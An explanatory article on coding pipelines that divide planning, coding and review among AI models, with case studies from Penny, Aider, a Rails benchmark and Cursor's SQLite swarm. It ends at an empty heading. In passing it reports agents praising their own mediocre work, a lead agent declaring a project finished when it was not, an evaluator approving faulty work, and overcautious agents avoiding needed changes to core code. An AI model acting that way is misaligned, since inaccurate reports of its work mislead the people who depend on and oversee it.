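# Coding pipelines that divide planning, retrieval, code writing and review among different AI models: safety and verification

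## How a pipeline of several models writes and checks code

In a multi-model coding pipeline, two or more language models share the work of changing a program. One model turns a request into written instructions, and another writes the code. In many systems, a third model or the first one then reviews the code before a person does.

The planner, which the coding tool Aider calls the architect, turns the request into instructions. It is usually a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time. People use frontier models over the internet and pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. The coder writes the program from the plan. It can be a cheaper hosted model or a local model, a smaller one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A reviewer reads the finished code and accepts it, rejects it or lists faults. A retrieval layer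 searches code, documentation or old notes and adds what it finds to a model's prompt. The harness is the ordinary program that connects these parts. It passes text between the models, runs tools and controls what happens next.

The coder often works from the planner's text, and the reviewer later compares the code with that same text. A mistake in the text can get through both stages, so it matters what information each stage does and doesn't receive.

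### A login page, step by step

*Penny*, an open-source project still in alpha, makes the flow easy to follow because most of what passes between its parts is saved in files. A frontier Claude model plans, a cheaper or local model codes, and a Python harness runs the checks. In a real run reported in the project's documentation, a developer wanted an admin login page in a Python web project. Claude Opus wrote the plan, and qwen3.5-9b, a local model with nine billion parameters, wrote the code on a laptop.

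The pipeline starts with the developer's request, typically a sentence or two. The request never includes the developer's full intent, which is everything they want the software to do. In the login run, the note "UI only, no backend auth" limits the work to a login form without authentication. Either the developer or the planner can set such a limit, and once it is in the plan, the later stages treat it the same way regardless of who set it.

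Claude, the planner, then inspects the repository (the project's folder of code) and writes a manifest. This structured text file contains the objective, the acceptance criteria, an ordered list of prompts for the coder, the paths that each step may and may not touch, the checks for each step and a limit on retries. The manifest is the specification, the written statement of required behaviour that the planner hands to the coder. If it is malformed, the planner has to try again. The developer then gets the plan with a summary of the checks and confirms or stops, unless the request was worded as "plan and execute".

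The coder receives none of the planner's conversation, so it gets what Claude read in the repository, considered and ruled out only if Claude wrote it into the manifest. How much to write there is a design choice. Anthropic, which makes Claude, described a different approach in March 2026. Its planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification but leaves out the fine technical detail, since an error there would carry over into the code. Before each stage of work, the coder and a reviewing agent then agree in writing on what will count as done. One such agreement, for the level editor of a game maker, had 27 criteria.

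The coder starts each step in a fresh session with a short prompt, so it has no information about the project until it receives some of the project's text. *Penny* has no separate retrieval layer. The step prompt tells the coder what to inspect, and the coder opens the files itself through Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets a model read and edit files and run commands. Other systems give the search to a separate component. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, describes how Devin, Cognition's coding agent, calls a subagent for knowledge of a codebase. In both designs, a query returns passages, and the coder cannot tell what the search missed. Such input makes up most of what a coding model processes. Raschka, in *Using Local Coding Agents*, logged a Claude Code run that took in about 578,000 tokens over 25 turns and put out about 4,500, apparently because the harness fed old messages, command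 outputs and file contents back in at every turn.

The coder now edits files and usually returns a message about the changes. *Penny* disregards this message, so a report that all tests pass does not affect whether the step counts as done. The harness recorded the state of the repository before the edits, and it compares the list of changed files with the paths the step allowed.

The harness then runs the tests. The first step of the login page had four checks. One confirmed that a file existed, and another that the page's code contained certain required strings. The other two ran commands, one to test the login handler's behaviour and one to run the project's test suite. All four steps of the plan passed on the first attempt, in about twelve minutes, with 39 assertions across the whole run. The coder wrote tests for the login page in the third step, and the final check ran the full suite,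 so part of the final evidence presumably came from the model being checked.

When a check fails, the harness starts the repair loop by opening a new session with the original step prompt, the relevant failures and the files as the last attempt left them. The session does not get the reasoning behind the failed attempt. This avoids a long transcript, but the session can repeat the same idea. By default, the run stops after two attempts and waits for the developer.

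No model reviews the finished code in *Penny*. The documentation tells the developer to read the final diff, the line-by-line record of changes, before merging it. Many other pipelines use a frontier model for this review. NUI Lab's *Local and frontier models*, a handbook page from June 2026, recommends that a local model draft the code, a frontier model check it, and a person review it last. Yan reports that review at Cognition worked best when the reviewer shared no context with the coder and started from the diff alone. Such a reviewer has to reason backward from the code, and it can question an instruction that was bad from the start, such as a user's request for an insecure design. But a diff contains only what changed, so the reviewer can't tell from it that the coder forgot a feature. A reviewer that also has the specification can look for the missing feature, but it is less likely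 to question the specification.

The reviewer's list of faults goes back to the coder for another round. Devin first filters the list against the user's instructions, which keeps the two agents from looping or doing work nobody asked for.

### Why people divide the work

The usual reason for dividing the work among models is price. Atomic Object's *A Hybrid Approach to Agentic Development with Local Models* describes an informal trial in which Opus planned a small blog application. Opus and a local model, Qwen3.6-27B, then each built it from the same list of features, and both versions worked on the first try. The Opus build cost an estimated $4.08 and had more maintainable code, while the local build had no token cost. The documentation of *Penny* is more cautious about savings, noting that the local model still uses electricity and time and that the developer still has to review the result.

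Some people want to keep material off other companies' servers. Raschka, for example, would rather have a local model process his receipts. Dividing the work between a planner and a coder does not by itself ensure this privacy, because in a design like Penny's the frontier model inspects the repository before it plans. *PlanTwin* (2026) describes an architecture intended to protect privacy. A trusted program on the user's machine turns the real environment into an abstract description, and the cloud planner works only from that description, so it never receives raw files, paths or credentials. The local side then validates and executes the plan.

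A third reason to divide the work is that it keeps contexts short. Models make worse decisions as their prompts grow, which Yan calls context rot, and Anthropic found that models lose coherence on long tasks as the context window fills up. A coding model that starts each step with a fresh context avoids some of this, provided the handoff includes enough information.

Finally, people hope that a separate reviewer will provide an independent check. Anthropic's engineers found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, and that it was much easier to tune a separate evaluator to be sceptical than to make the coder critical of itself. Cognition reports that its review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, and counts about 58 percent of them as severe, but it gives no false alarm rate alongside these figures. A second model's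 review is also less useful than it appears if the two models have correlated errors, meaning that they go wrong on the same items more often than they would if their errors were independent.

### Conformance, validation and the two ways to be wrong

A conformance check tests whether the code meets its specification, while validation tests whether the specification or the finished software matches what the developer intended. Penny's harness checked conformance when it searched the login page for required strings. A developer validates the page by opening it and deciding whether it is what they had in mind. Confirming the plan is also validation, to the extent that the developer reads the plan. A pipeline can automate conformance checks almost without limit, but validation requires some access to the intent, which in most pipelines only the developer has.

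Every check also needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether a program's output is right. An oracle can be, for example, a test with a known answer or a trusted older program that should give the same results. In the login run, the oracle was mostly the checks the planner had written.

A check can fail in two directions. False acceptance is passing wrong code, and false rejection is refusing correct code. The rates are conditional probabilities:

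$$\text{false acceptance rate} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}), \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{correct}).$$

Both rates are needed, because a reviewer that rejects everything never accepts a wrong program but also rejects every correct one. A user who receives an accepted change wants to know the probability that it is correct, $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accept})$, which also depends on how much of the incoming code was wrong.

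### Reading the code and running it

A reviewer model that reads code and answers yes or no relies on its own judgement, whereas a check by execution runs the program and bases the verdict on what the program does.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested only how well models judge code. They paired each of more than 700 short programming tasks with a correct and a buggy solution, then asked five models whether the code met the requirement. With a plain yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o accepted only 2.4 percent of the buggy programs on one benchmark, HumanEval, but rejected 26.2 percent of the correct ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, it rejected 73.2 percent of the correct programs. Across all five models, nearly half of the explanations for false rejections described a logic error that did not exist, and another 14 percent relied on a requirement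 that the task had never stated. The models are old and the functions are small, so these rates should not be applied to current frontier reviewers. The more durable finding is probably that asking a reviewer for more explanation can make it stricter without making it more accurate.

On real repositories, reviewers also make the opposite error and accept faulty patches. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework, in which an agent had to make a database filter reject values that are not true or false. Its patch checked whether the value was in the pair `(True, False)` and included its own test. The patch looks right, but in Python the integer 1 equals `True`, so the filter still accepts 1 and the project's official test fails. A small reviewer that had only the diff accepted all nine omissions drawn from real patches.

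Guo and colleagues then added the results of the official tests to the reviewers' prompts. When GPT-4.1 worked from organised but unchecked notes, it had caught 69 percent of defective patches and wrongly rejected 62 percent of good ones. With the test results, it classified all 122 patches correctly. Guo and colleagues stress that this is an upper limit, because nobody has the official tests while the software is still being written.

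A working pipeline has to make its own tests, and these are weaker. In the same study a model wrote a test for each patch, and the harness kept the test only if it failed on the code before the patch. If the patched code still failed, the patch really was defective 82 percent of the time. If it passed, the patch was correct only 30 percent of the time. Since 32 of the 121 patches in that set were correct to begin with, about 26 percent, a pass was hardly evidence at all, and even the 82 percent is a modest step up from a base of 74. (This assumes that the patches with a usable test were a typical mix.)

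Larger test suites can also pass wrong code and reject correct code. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human commits in open-source projects with model-written ones, ran the projects' own test suites and inspected 212 cases by hand. A high pass rate did not guarantee correct code. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the reverse problem in model-written suites, which rejected 94 to 99.8 percent of wrong solutions but accepted only 19 to 42 percent of correct ones. Suites that accepted the reference solution rejected at most 5 percent of other correct solutions. Running each suite against a known good solution would therefore expose most of the bad suites, but a pipeline building something new has no such solution.

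Execution also takes more setup, because each repository needs a working environment before its tests will run. To avoid this setup, *Dockerless* (2026) proposes a verifier that judges patches without running them. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on what information the model has. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), single model calls that had a correct patch for comparison reached 80 to 87 percent accuracy against real test runs, but few pipelines have a correct patch to compare with. The two kinds of check seem to miss different things. *R2E-Gym* (2025) reports that tests often fail to separate good candidates from bad ones, while models rely on style. In the same paper, selecting patches by either method alone levelled off at 42 to 43 percent on a benchmark of real GitHub issues, and combining them reached 51 percent.

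Actual systems can combine execution with a model's judgment. Anthropic's evaluator runs the application and clicks through it in a browser, but a model decides what to click and whether the outcome is good enough. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults and approved the work anyway. Penny's tests pass or fail automatically, but a model chooses the criteria beforehand. Penny's documentation describes this limit as "Plan quality is the ceiling."

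### Where an error can enter

- The plan: the planner misreads the intent, or writes a check that a wrong program can pass.
- The handoff: the planner settles a question in its own conversation and leaves the answer out of the specification.
- The context: the text that reaches the coder is incomplete, out of date or planted by an attacker.
- The code: the coder has everything it needs and still gets part of the task wrong.
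- The review: a check passes wrong code, or refuses correct code and sends it into a repair loop that may break it.

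## Two models or one: Aider's architect mode and a 2026 Rails benchmark

The simplest divided pipeline has a planner, a coder and no reviewer. Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs in a terminal, added this kind of pipeline in September 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first o1 reasoning models. According to Aider's *Separating code reasoning and editing* (2024), these models were good at working out solutions but often got the format of their file edits wrong. Aider can only apply edits that follow a set format, so a correct solution could still fail.

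### Aider's architect and editor

In Aider's normal mode, one model solves the problem and writes the formatted edits in a single answer. Architect mode uses two requests. In the first, the architect describes a solution in any format. In the second, the editor turns that description into edits, either as a diff or as a full new copy of each file. The editor needs little reasoning, so it has a much easier job than the coder in *Penny*, which has to write a program from a list of requirements.

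Aider tested the idea on 133 small Python exercises from Exercism, a collection of programming practice problems. The table gives some of the pass rates, with the equivalent number of exercises for each.

| Architect | Editor | Edit format | Pass rate | Exercises solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | none | diff | 79.7% | 106 |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek | diff | 80.5% | 107 |
| o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | diff | 82.7% | 110 |
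| o1-preview | DeepSeek or o1-mini | whole file | 85.0% | 113 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | none | diff | 77.4% | 103 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek | diff | 78.9% | 105 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | diff | 80.5% | 107 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | none | whole file | 55.6% | 74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | whole file | 60.2% | 80 |

The best pairs solved seven more exercises than o1-preview alone. But those pairs wrote whole files, while o1-preview alone wrote diffs. When DeepSeek also wrote diffs, the gain was one exercise. The comparison doesn't include o1-preview writing whole files alone, so it can't separate the effect of the second model from that of the format.

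Nearly all of o1-mini's gain when paired with DeepSeek came from the change in edit format. o1-mini scored 61.1 percent alone with diffs and 71.4 percent with DeepSeek writing whole files. Aider's *Code editing leaderboard* also lists o1-mini writing whole files alone, at 70.7 percent, which is one fewer exercise solved than the pair.

The leaderboard also lists the share of exercises in which each model kept to the edit format. For o1-preview it was 93.2 percent, so the model made formatting errors in about nine exercises, enough to account for its whole gain of seven. Formatting errors explain less of the other models' gains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the format in 99.2 percent of exercises, yet solved four more when serving as both architect and editor. GPT-4o-mini made no formatting errors and gained six.

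A second pass therefore seems to help even when the same model does both jobs. Aider says this is because a single prompt splits the model's attention between solving the problem and formatting the answer. The model may also benefit from having a written solution to work from. Sonnet did slightly better as its own editor than with DeepSeek in that role.

All of these gains are small for a set of 133 exercises. At a pass rate near 80 percent, the standard error is about 3.5 points, or between four and five exercises. Comparing two setups on the same exercises removes some of that uncertainty, but a difference of one exercise is still very weak evidence that one setup is better.

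A single model soon almost matched the best pairs: the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 112 exercises alone, one fewer than they did. Aider has since moved to a harder set of exercises. Its current documentation, *Chat modes*, still recommends architect mode for models that cannot solve a problem and format the edits in one request, and warns that two requests can take longer and cost more.

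### A Rails app with a planner and a cheaper coder

Fabio Akita, a developer who blogs as AkitaOnRails, tried a fuller division of the work in April 2026. In his *LLM Benchmarks*, a frontier model planned an entire web application and a cheaper model was supposed to write it. The task was to build a chat site like ChatGPT from scratch in Ruby on Rails, a web framework. The site had to connect to its language model through RubyLLM, a less popular Ruby library whose commands many models got wrong.

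Akita scored each app out of 100 by reading the code. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Coding Benchmark (May 2026)* (2026) gives 25 points for a complete delivery (including the README and the files for running the app in a container), 20 for correct use of RubyLLM and 15 for the quality of the tests. The other 40 cover criteria such as error handling and whether the app remembers a conversation.

Reading the code revealed faults that automatic checks had missed. DeepSeek V3.2 invented a RubyLLM class and then wrote tests against a mock of it. Grok 4.3's app passed the startup check, although the interactive part of its interface didn't work.

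But Akita at first judged the RubyLLM calls from memory and marked several models down for inventing commands. When he read the library's source code, he found that two forms he had called errors were valid. He did not apply this correction to all of his conclusions. He had reported that Opus 4.7 wrote worse code in Claude Code than in opencode, an open-source harness, and the faults he cited were those same two forms. That comparison needs a new audit before anyone relies on it.

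In the first round, the planner could call a cheaper model but did not have to. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks Part 2* (2026) explains that the developer registers the cheaper model as a subagent with a short description, which the planner uses to decide whether to call it. Akita found no delegation in the logs of seven runs, but one of those runs was Opus alone, so only six planners had the choice.

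Akita thinks the planners didn't delegate because the parts of a new app depend too much on one another. The instructions may also have discouraged delegation. Under one description, Opus was supposed to delegate proactively, except for architectural decisions that involve several files. Akita points out that building a whole Rails app consists largely of such decisions.

Readers objected that the descriptions had been too weak, so Akita wrote a prompt that forbade the planner to edit files or run commands, which forced it to send every change to the coder. It sent between 5 and 15 tasks per run. The seven pairs scored from 90 to 95, below the 97 that Opus had scored alone in opencode.

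**External orchestration.** In the last round, Opus ran in Claude Code and started the coder as a separate program. It wrote each task to a file, launched opencode with only the cheaper model available, read the output and chose the next task. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 94 after nine tasks, including at least one repair. Kimi K2.6 needed five tasks and no repairs, and it matched Opus's score of 97.

| Planner and coder | Method | Coder alone | Pair | Minutes | Listed cost |
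|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 alone | none | none | 97 (alone) | 18 | $1.10 or about $4 |
| Opus and Kimi K2.6 | forced | 87 | 95 | 25 | $2–4 |
| Opus and GLM 5.1 | forced | 46 | 93 | 13 | $0.50 plus subscription |
| Opus and Qwen 3.6 Plus | forced | 71 | 92 | varied | $0.50 |
| Opus and Sonnet 4.6 | forced | 78 | 92 | 25 | $5.77 |
| Opus and Haiku 4.5 | forced | not listed | 90 | 19 | $3.49 |
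| GPT 5.4, highest and medium effort | forced | not listed | 94 | 30 | $1–3 |
| GPT 5.4, highest and low effort | forced | not listed | 94 | 53 | $3–6 |
| Opus and Kimi K2.6 | external | 87 | 97 | 30–40 | $5–7 |
| Opus and Qwen 3.6 Plus | external | 71 | 94 | about 40 | $6–7 |

With the planner, GLM's score rose from 46 to 93, Qwen's from 71 to 94 and Kimi's from 87 to 97. Akita observes that weaker coders gained more, but this is almost automatic because every pair finished between 90 and 97. More usefully, the pairs' scores were close to the planner's, however well the coder did alone. Aider's results looked similar. DeepSeek's models of the time solved about 70 to 73 percent of the exercises alone, but DeepSeek reached 85 percent with o1-preview's solutions.

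Working alone, GLM had invented RubyLLM commands and thrown away the conversation history with every request. In the forced run, Opus's prompts named the real commands, and the invented ones disappeared. A plan can evidently carry the planner's knowledge of a library if the planner writes it down. Akita had argued a week earlier that this couldn't work because a plan does not carry such knowledge. A fuzzing study discussed later examines what happens to the knowledge the planner leaves out.

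The rubric probably suits planned work too, because a planner can list a README, container files, error handling and realistic tests for the coder to supply. Opus read the coder's output between tasks in the last round, but the rubric grades the finished app, so the scores can't be used to measure how often Opus accepted faulty work as a reviewer.

### The planner's hidden cost

In the external runs, the coder's log recorded only the coder's cost, $0.74 for Qwen and $0.37 for Kimi. Opus ran in a different program, so Akita had to estimate its cost afterwards. The two builds took 14 tasks in total, with three to five Opus turns per task at $0.15 to $0.25 per turn, which gives a range of $6.30 to $17.50. Akita estimated about $11, roughly ten times the coders' combined cost.

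External orchestration cost about $6 per app, one and a half times the $4 he reports for Opus alone. He concludes that it cost three times as much, but he compares about $12 for two apps with $4 for one.

That cost for Opus alone is uncertain. The same page lists it as about $1.10 in one table and about $4 elsewhere, and the July instalment of AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026) gives about $7.00. Most of the pairs were more expensive than Opus alone if it cost $1.10, but none were if it cost $7.00. The $0.50 listed for the GLM and Qwen pairs is also hard to believe as a total, since Akita puts the planner's share of the comparable Kimi run at $2 to $3.

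Akita accepts one saving as real. GPT 5.4 scored 97 alone at its highest reasoning effort, for about $16. When it planned at that setting and wrote the code at medium effort, it scored 94 for $1 to $3. The clearest saving in the benchmark therefore came from using the same model in both roles, which had also improved Sonnet's results in Aider.

### The files DeepSeek did not write

Several forced runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the coder appeared to finish normally. One of them produced about 1,900 files, none of which DeepSeek had written.

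The cause was a mismatch between opencode and DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek V4 Pro returns a field of reasoning text with every answer, and the servers reject the next request unless it includes that field. A software library inside opencode removed the field, so every conversation failed at the second request. Opencode recorded the error only in its event log and gave the work to a general-purpose agent that ran on Opus. This fallback let Opus write code even though the planner's prompt had forbidden it.

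Akita discovered this only in the external round, where opencode had no other model to fall back on. DeepSeek failed at the second request under all three reasoning settings he tried. One user's bug report, *The deepseek-v4-pro api cannot be used normally*, shows that Cursor, an AI code editor, had the same incompatibility. The user got no code, but Cursor displayed the error.

A silent fallback can undermine code review and privacy as well as benchmarks. If a team has a cheap model write code and Opus review it, a silent switch to Opus for the writing would leave Opus reviewing its own code, while the configuration file still showed two models. If the team had chosen a local model as the coder to keep its code private, the switch could also send that code to an outside company.

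Wrong attributions are hard to remove once people have drawn conclusions from them. DeepSeek had also received a solo score of 69 in opencode, but the May instalment of AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026) says this score reflects mixed authorship, because Opus had produced most of the output. Yet the same article says a better harness raised DeepSeek's score by 15 to 20 points, which only makes sense if DeepSeek earned the 69. It also treats a fault in that app's conversation memory as typical of DeepSeek.

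For the rerun in May, Akita connected Claude Code to DeepSeek through a service that handled the reasoning field correctly. DeepSeek scored 84 alone and 89 with Sonnet available as a subagent. This time he checked the billing, which listed every token under DeepSeek and none under Sonnet. His program also logged the settings that redirected the requests.

Billing settles the question when only one model has charges. If two models have charges, the bill shows that both did some work, but it can't show which of them wrote a particular file. A log for a mixed pipeline needs to record at least:

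- for each call, the role, the model that the harness requested, the model that actually answered, the tokens and cost, and any error;
- for each file change, the call that produced it;
- for each fallback, the reason and the replacement model;
- the version and settings of the harness.

The same log should include the planner's calls, which would also have made Akita's $11 estimate unnecessary. In an experiment, turning fallbacks off is safer still, because the run then fails if the coder fails. This also matters for the other forced runs in opencode, including the one in which GLM rose from 46 to 93. That result is only as reliable as the evidence that GLM, and not the fallback, wrote the files.

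### What the Rails scores can support

This was one person's test of one small app, and most pairs have a single score. Akita says the project is simple, at the level of an early junior developer, with no old code to understand. The grading also seems to vary by a few points, since his article on the single models gives both 84 and 87 for Kimi alone, and both 43 and 46 for GLM. Opus alone and the pairs that scored 94 are also only three points apart, so the benchmark can't reliably rank them. The evidence is much stronger that GLM did poorly alone and well with a detailed plan, provided that GLM actually wrote the code.

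AkitaOnRails (2026) replaced the test in July because 15 of its 40 results had reached the highest tier. The new version has harder requirements, such as preserving a conversation through a server restart, and Akita now treats differences of one or two points among the leaders as noise. On this test, Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 each scored 91 alone, at listed costs of $44.28 and $2.64. They ran in different harnesses, so the results don't isolate the difference between the models. Still, if Kimi as the coder can match Opus as the planner when each works alone, a plan from Opus would add little, and the cheapest pipeline may be Kimi by itself.

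More runs and more tasks would reduce the noise but not remove it. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested eight single models on 21 tasks in an existing Rails application, with three attempts at each task. In a September update to the benchmark, Ruby on Rails (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved around 95 percent of the tasks in preliminary runs but did worse in the official run.

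Akita also limits his conclusion to work whose parts depend closely on one another. He expects a cheap coder to make more sense when a planner can write one set of instructions for the same change in 50 files, because the cost of planning is then spread over all 50. His own app was too small to test this, but Cursor's SQLite experiment measured the cost of cheap coders on a much larger job.

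## A planner and cheap workers at scale: Cursor's SQLite experiment

In July 2026, Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, tested cheap coding models on a much larger job. Frontier models planned a whole database engine and cheaper models wrote it, with many agents working in parallel in what the company calls a swarm. Lin gives Cursor's account of the experiment in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*.

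### The manual and the hidden test

Cursor asked the agents to rebuild SQLite in the programming language Rust. SQLite is a small database engine that other programs embed to store and search their data. Cursor gave the agents SQLite's 835-page manual and told them to implement all of it, but withheld the source code, the tests, the compiled program and internet access. The models had probably still seen at least some of SQLite's code in training, because it is in the public domain.

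Cursor graded each run by the share of queries that the new engine answered correctly in sqllogictest, the SQLite project's test suite of millions of database queries. The agents didn't know the suite existed, so they couldn't write code to fit it. After each run, Cursor's staff also reviewed the work for cheating and for features that the agents had built only in the areas the tests covered.

The expected answers in this suite come from other databases. SQLite's *About Sqllogictest* explains that the program first runs a script of queries on a reference engine, such as MySQL, and records the results. It then runs the same queries on the engine under test and compares the results. Unlike most of the checks in Penny's login run, this oracle was independent of the planner, the coder and every reviewer in the swarm.

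### Why the planners write no code

The swarm organizes its work as a tree. A planner at the root splits the goal into parts and can give a large part to another planner, which splits it again. Coders, which Cursor calls workers, carry out single pieces at the ends of the branches. The number of levels isn't fixed in advance, so a complicated part of the database can get more planners than a simple one.

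Cursor arrived at this structure after several failures on an earlier project, a web browser that a swarm built from scratch. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the first version had no planners. Equal agents shared a file that listed who was doing what, and each had to lock the file before changing it. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the output of one to three. Later, one lead agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code, edited files and merged the results. It sometimes stopped launching other agents, did the work itself or declared the project finished when it wasn't. Lin thinks this happened because the agent had too many jobs.

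In the final browser design, planners wrote no code, and coders knew only their own task. Each coder worked on its own copy of the project and, when it finished, sent the planner a note listing its changes and any concerns, findings and departures from the instructions. The planner could therefore learn that its plan was wrong, which a one-way handoff doesn't allow.

Lin explains that separating planning from coding in the SQLite swarm keeps low-level detail out of the planner's context and lets each coder use all of its context for one narrow piece. He suspects that this helps more than working in parallel does, though Cursor did not run a version in which planners also wrote code.

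### The four mixes and their costs

Cursor tested four combinations of models, each with both the old harness from the browser project and the new one. It also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone to see what they would cost, but graded those runs only informally. Cursor gives some of the costs only in a chart. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists the chart's values.

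| Planner | Coder | Total cost, new harness | Final grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | 100% |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | 100% |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 | informal only |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 | informal only |

After four hours, the four runs with the new harness scored between 73 and 85 percent. The old harness scored between 11 and 77 percent, and did worse than the new one with every mix. All four new runs later passed the whole suite. Lin does not say how long that took, or how a team without the hidden suite would have known that a run at 80 percent still got a fifth of the queries wrong.

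In the cheapest run, the coders used the great majority of the tokens but cost only $411. That leaves about $928, or 69 percent of the bill, for Opus, the planner, because each Opus token cost so much more. When GPT-5.5 filled both roles, the coders cost $9,373 and the planner about $1,192. The two planners cost roughly the same, so nearly all of the $9,226 difference between the runs came from the coders.

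The Decoder attributes the cost gap between the coders almost entirely to price, but its own token figures suggest that quantity mattered at least as much. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens, while the run with Opus and Composer used 2.6 billion. If coders accounted for about 90 percent of the tokens in both runs, Composer's tokens cost about a quarter as much as GPT-5.5's, and Composer used between a sixth and a fifth as many.

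These runs don't show why GPT-5.5 used so many. The prompts may have suited it badly. Cursor had wanted to use the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model followed emphatic wording so literally that its runs went out of control, and Cursor had no time to adjust the prompts. A high cost in this experiment may be partly due to prompts that Cursor had developed with other models.

In the Fable 5 run, costs rose in a different way. Fable's tokens cost about twice as much as Opus's, but it used so few that planning cost slightly less. Its coders, however, used several times as many tokens as the coders working under Opus. By subtraction, they cost more than $1,300, over three times as much as Opus's coders, although both runs used Composer. Fable's plans may have left more for the coders to work out, or Fable may have planned a larger program, since the finished engine had 9,908 lines of code, against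 4,645 in the Opus run. With one reported run per mix, the difference could also be chance. Either way, what the planner costs is a poor guide to the cost of carrying out its plan.

The Opus hybrid cost about a quarter as much as Opus alone, and the Fable hybrid about a ninth as much as Fable alone. These savings are far larger than those from any pair of different models in Akita's small Rails app, and they fit his expectation that planning is more worthwhile over many coding tasks. But Cursor didn't formally grade the single-model runs, so it hasn't shown that the hybrids matched their quality.

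Cursor also didn't run Composer as both planner and coder, so it is impossible to say how much the frontier planner contributed. Grok 4.5 in both roles reached 100 percent for $1,928, less than the Fable hybrid cost, so separating the roles may matter more than giving them to different models. Lin says Cursor would like to test every combination of planner and coder.

### How the agents got in each other's way

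Agents save their changes to a shared codebase as commits, and a merge conflict arises when two commits change the same code in incompatible ways. With Grok 4.5 and the old harness, the swarm made 68,000 commits in two hours and had more than 70,000 conflicts before Cursor paused it. With the new harness, Grok made commits about one seventieth as fast and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Agents in the old swarm were evidently mostly undoing or repeating one another's work.

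One cause was that two planners could decide the same question without knowing about each other. Suppose one plans the code that sorts rows and another plans the code that searches an index. Both need a rule for comparing a number with text, and if they choose different rules, a query may return different rows depending on whether an index exists. Lin calls this split-brain design. It was visible in the old Grok run's 54 crates (Rust packages), including three separate ones for SQL, the database's query language. The new run ended up with nine crates.

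Cursor addressed this through the prompts, which now tell a planner to make design decisions itself instead of delegating them, and to make sure that no two of the tasks it hands out settle the same design question.

Even planners that knew about each other could disagree and keep reversing each other's changes. Software for merging files can't resolve these disputes, because both versions may be valid code. Cursor therefore has agents write their decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision includes a reference to its document, and the compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, checks the reference. If two documents contradict each other, another agent merges them, and the new decision reaches the dependent code through the references. The compiler can establish that a reference points to something, but a reviewer or a test must still check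 whether the code follows the decision.

The coders were also bad at resolving their own merge conflicts and tended to overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own. In the new swarm, a neutral agent that wrote neither change merges the two. The browser swarm once had a similar agent, an integrator that checked and merged everything, but hundreds of coders had to wait for it and Cursor removed it. The neutral agent avoids most of that queue because it handles only conflicting changes.

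Very large files made collisions more likely. In the old Grok run, 1,173 agents edited the most contested file, which accumulated 7,771 conflicts. The worst file in the new run had 47. Coders can now flag an oversized file, and the system then blocks further commits to it while another agent splits it up.

Models also had the opposite problem of being too cautious. They have learned from working with people to leave a project's core code alone, even when it needs to change. Cursor now lets a coder change core code outside its task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and the agents responsible for that code find the comment and update their parts.

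The agents also keep a shared folder of notes called the Field Guide. They decide what goes into it, within a length limit, and the harness puts the guide's index into every agent's prompt at the start. This saves each new agent from rediscovering the same surprises, but a wrong entry in the index would also reach every new agent. Lin calls the guide an early experiment and gives no measurement of its effect.

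Cursor introduced these changes together, so the comparison of old and new harnesses supports them only as a group. It can't show which change helped most or whether any had no effect.

### Reviewers with different views

Cursor tried giving some reviewers the coder's full transcript, others only its output, and others only the codebase. It also tried reviewers that ran on other models, which had different training and personalities.

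These reviewers will probably find different faults. A reviewer that reads the transcript can see that the coder guessed at a rule or abandoned a failing test, but it may also accept the faulty reasoning behind the coder's mistakes. A reviewer that sees only the output must judge the change itself, much like Cognition's reviewer, which works from the diff. A reviewer that sees only the codebase can more easily detect two parts that do the same job.

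Lin reports that no single view caught everything but that "decorrelated lenses stack", meaning that reviewers who miss different faults catch more together than any one of them does alone. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults independently, together they miss only 4 percent, but if they always miss the same faults, the second adds nothing. Later sections cover how often different models make the same mistakes and how much a second reviewer helps in measured trials.

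Lin suspects that the stacked reviews contributed a great deal to the quality of the runs, but the evidence so far is the impression of people who watched the runs. Cursor doesn't report any run without the reviews, how many faults they found or how often they wrongly rejected work, and it doesn't rank the different views.

Lin also doesn't say what the reviewers compared the code with. One or more planners turned pages of the manual into short tasks for the coders. If a planner misread the manual, the code would still match the task, so a reviewer would need the manual itself to detect the mistake.

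Strict review also causes problems at this scale. In the browser project, Cursor at first required every commit to be completely correct. A single typo could then stop the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks and tried to fix the same error at once. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady rate of errors and recommended that an agent regularly clean up a separate copy of the code for release.

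### What a perfect grade leaves out

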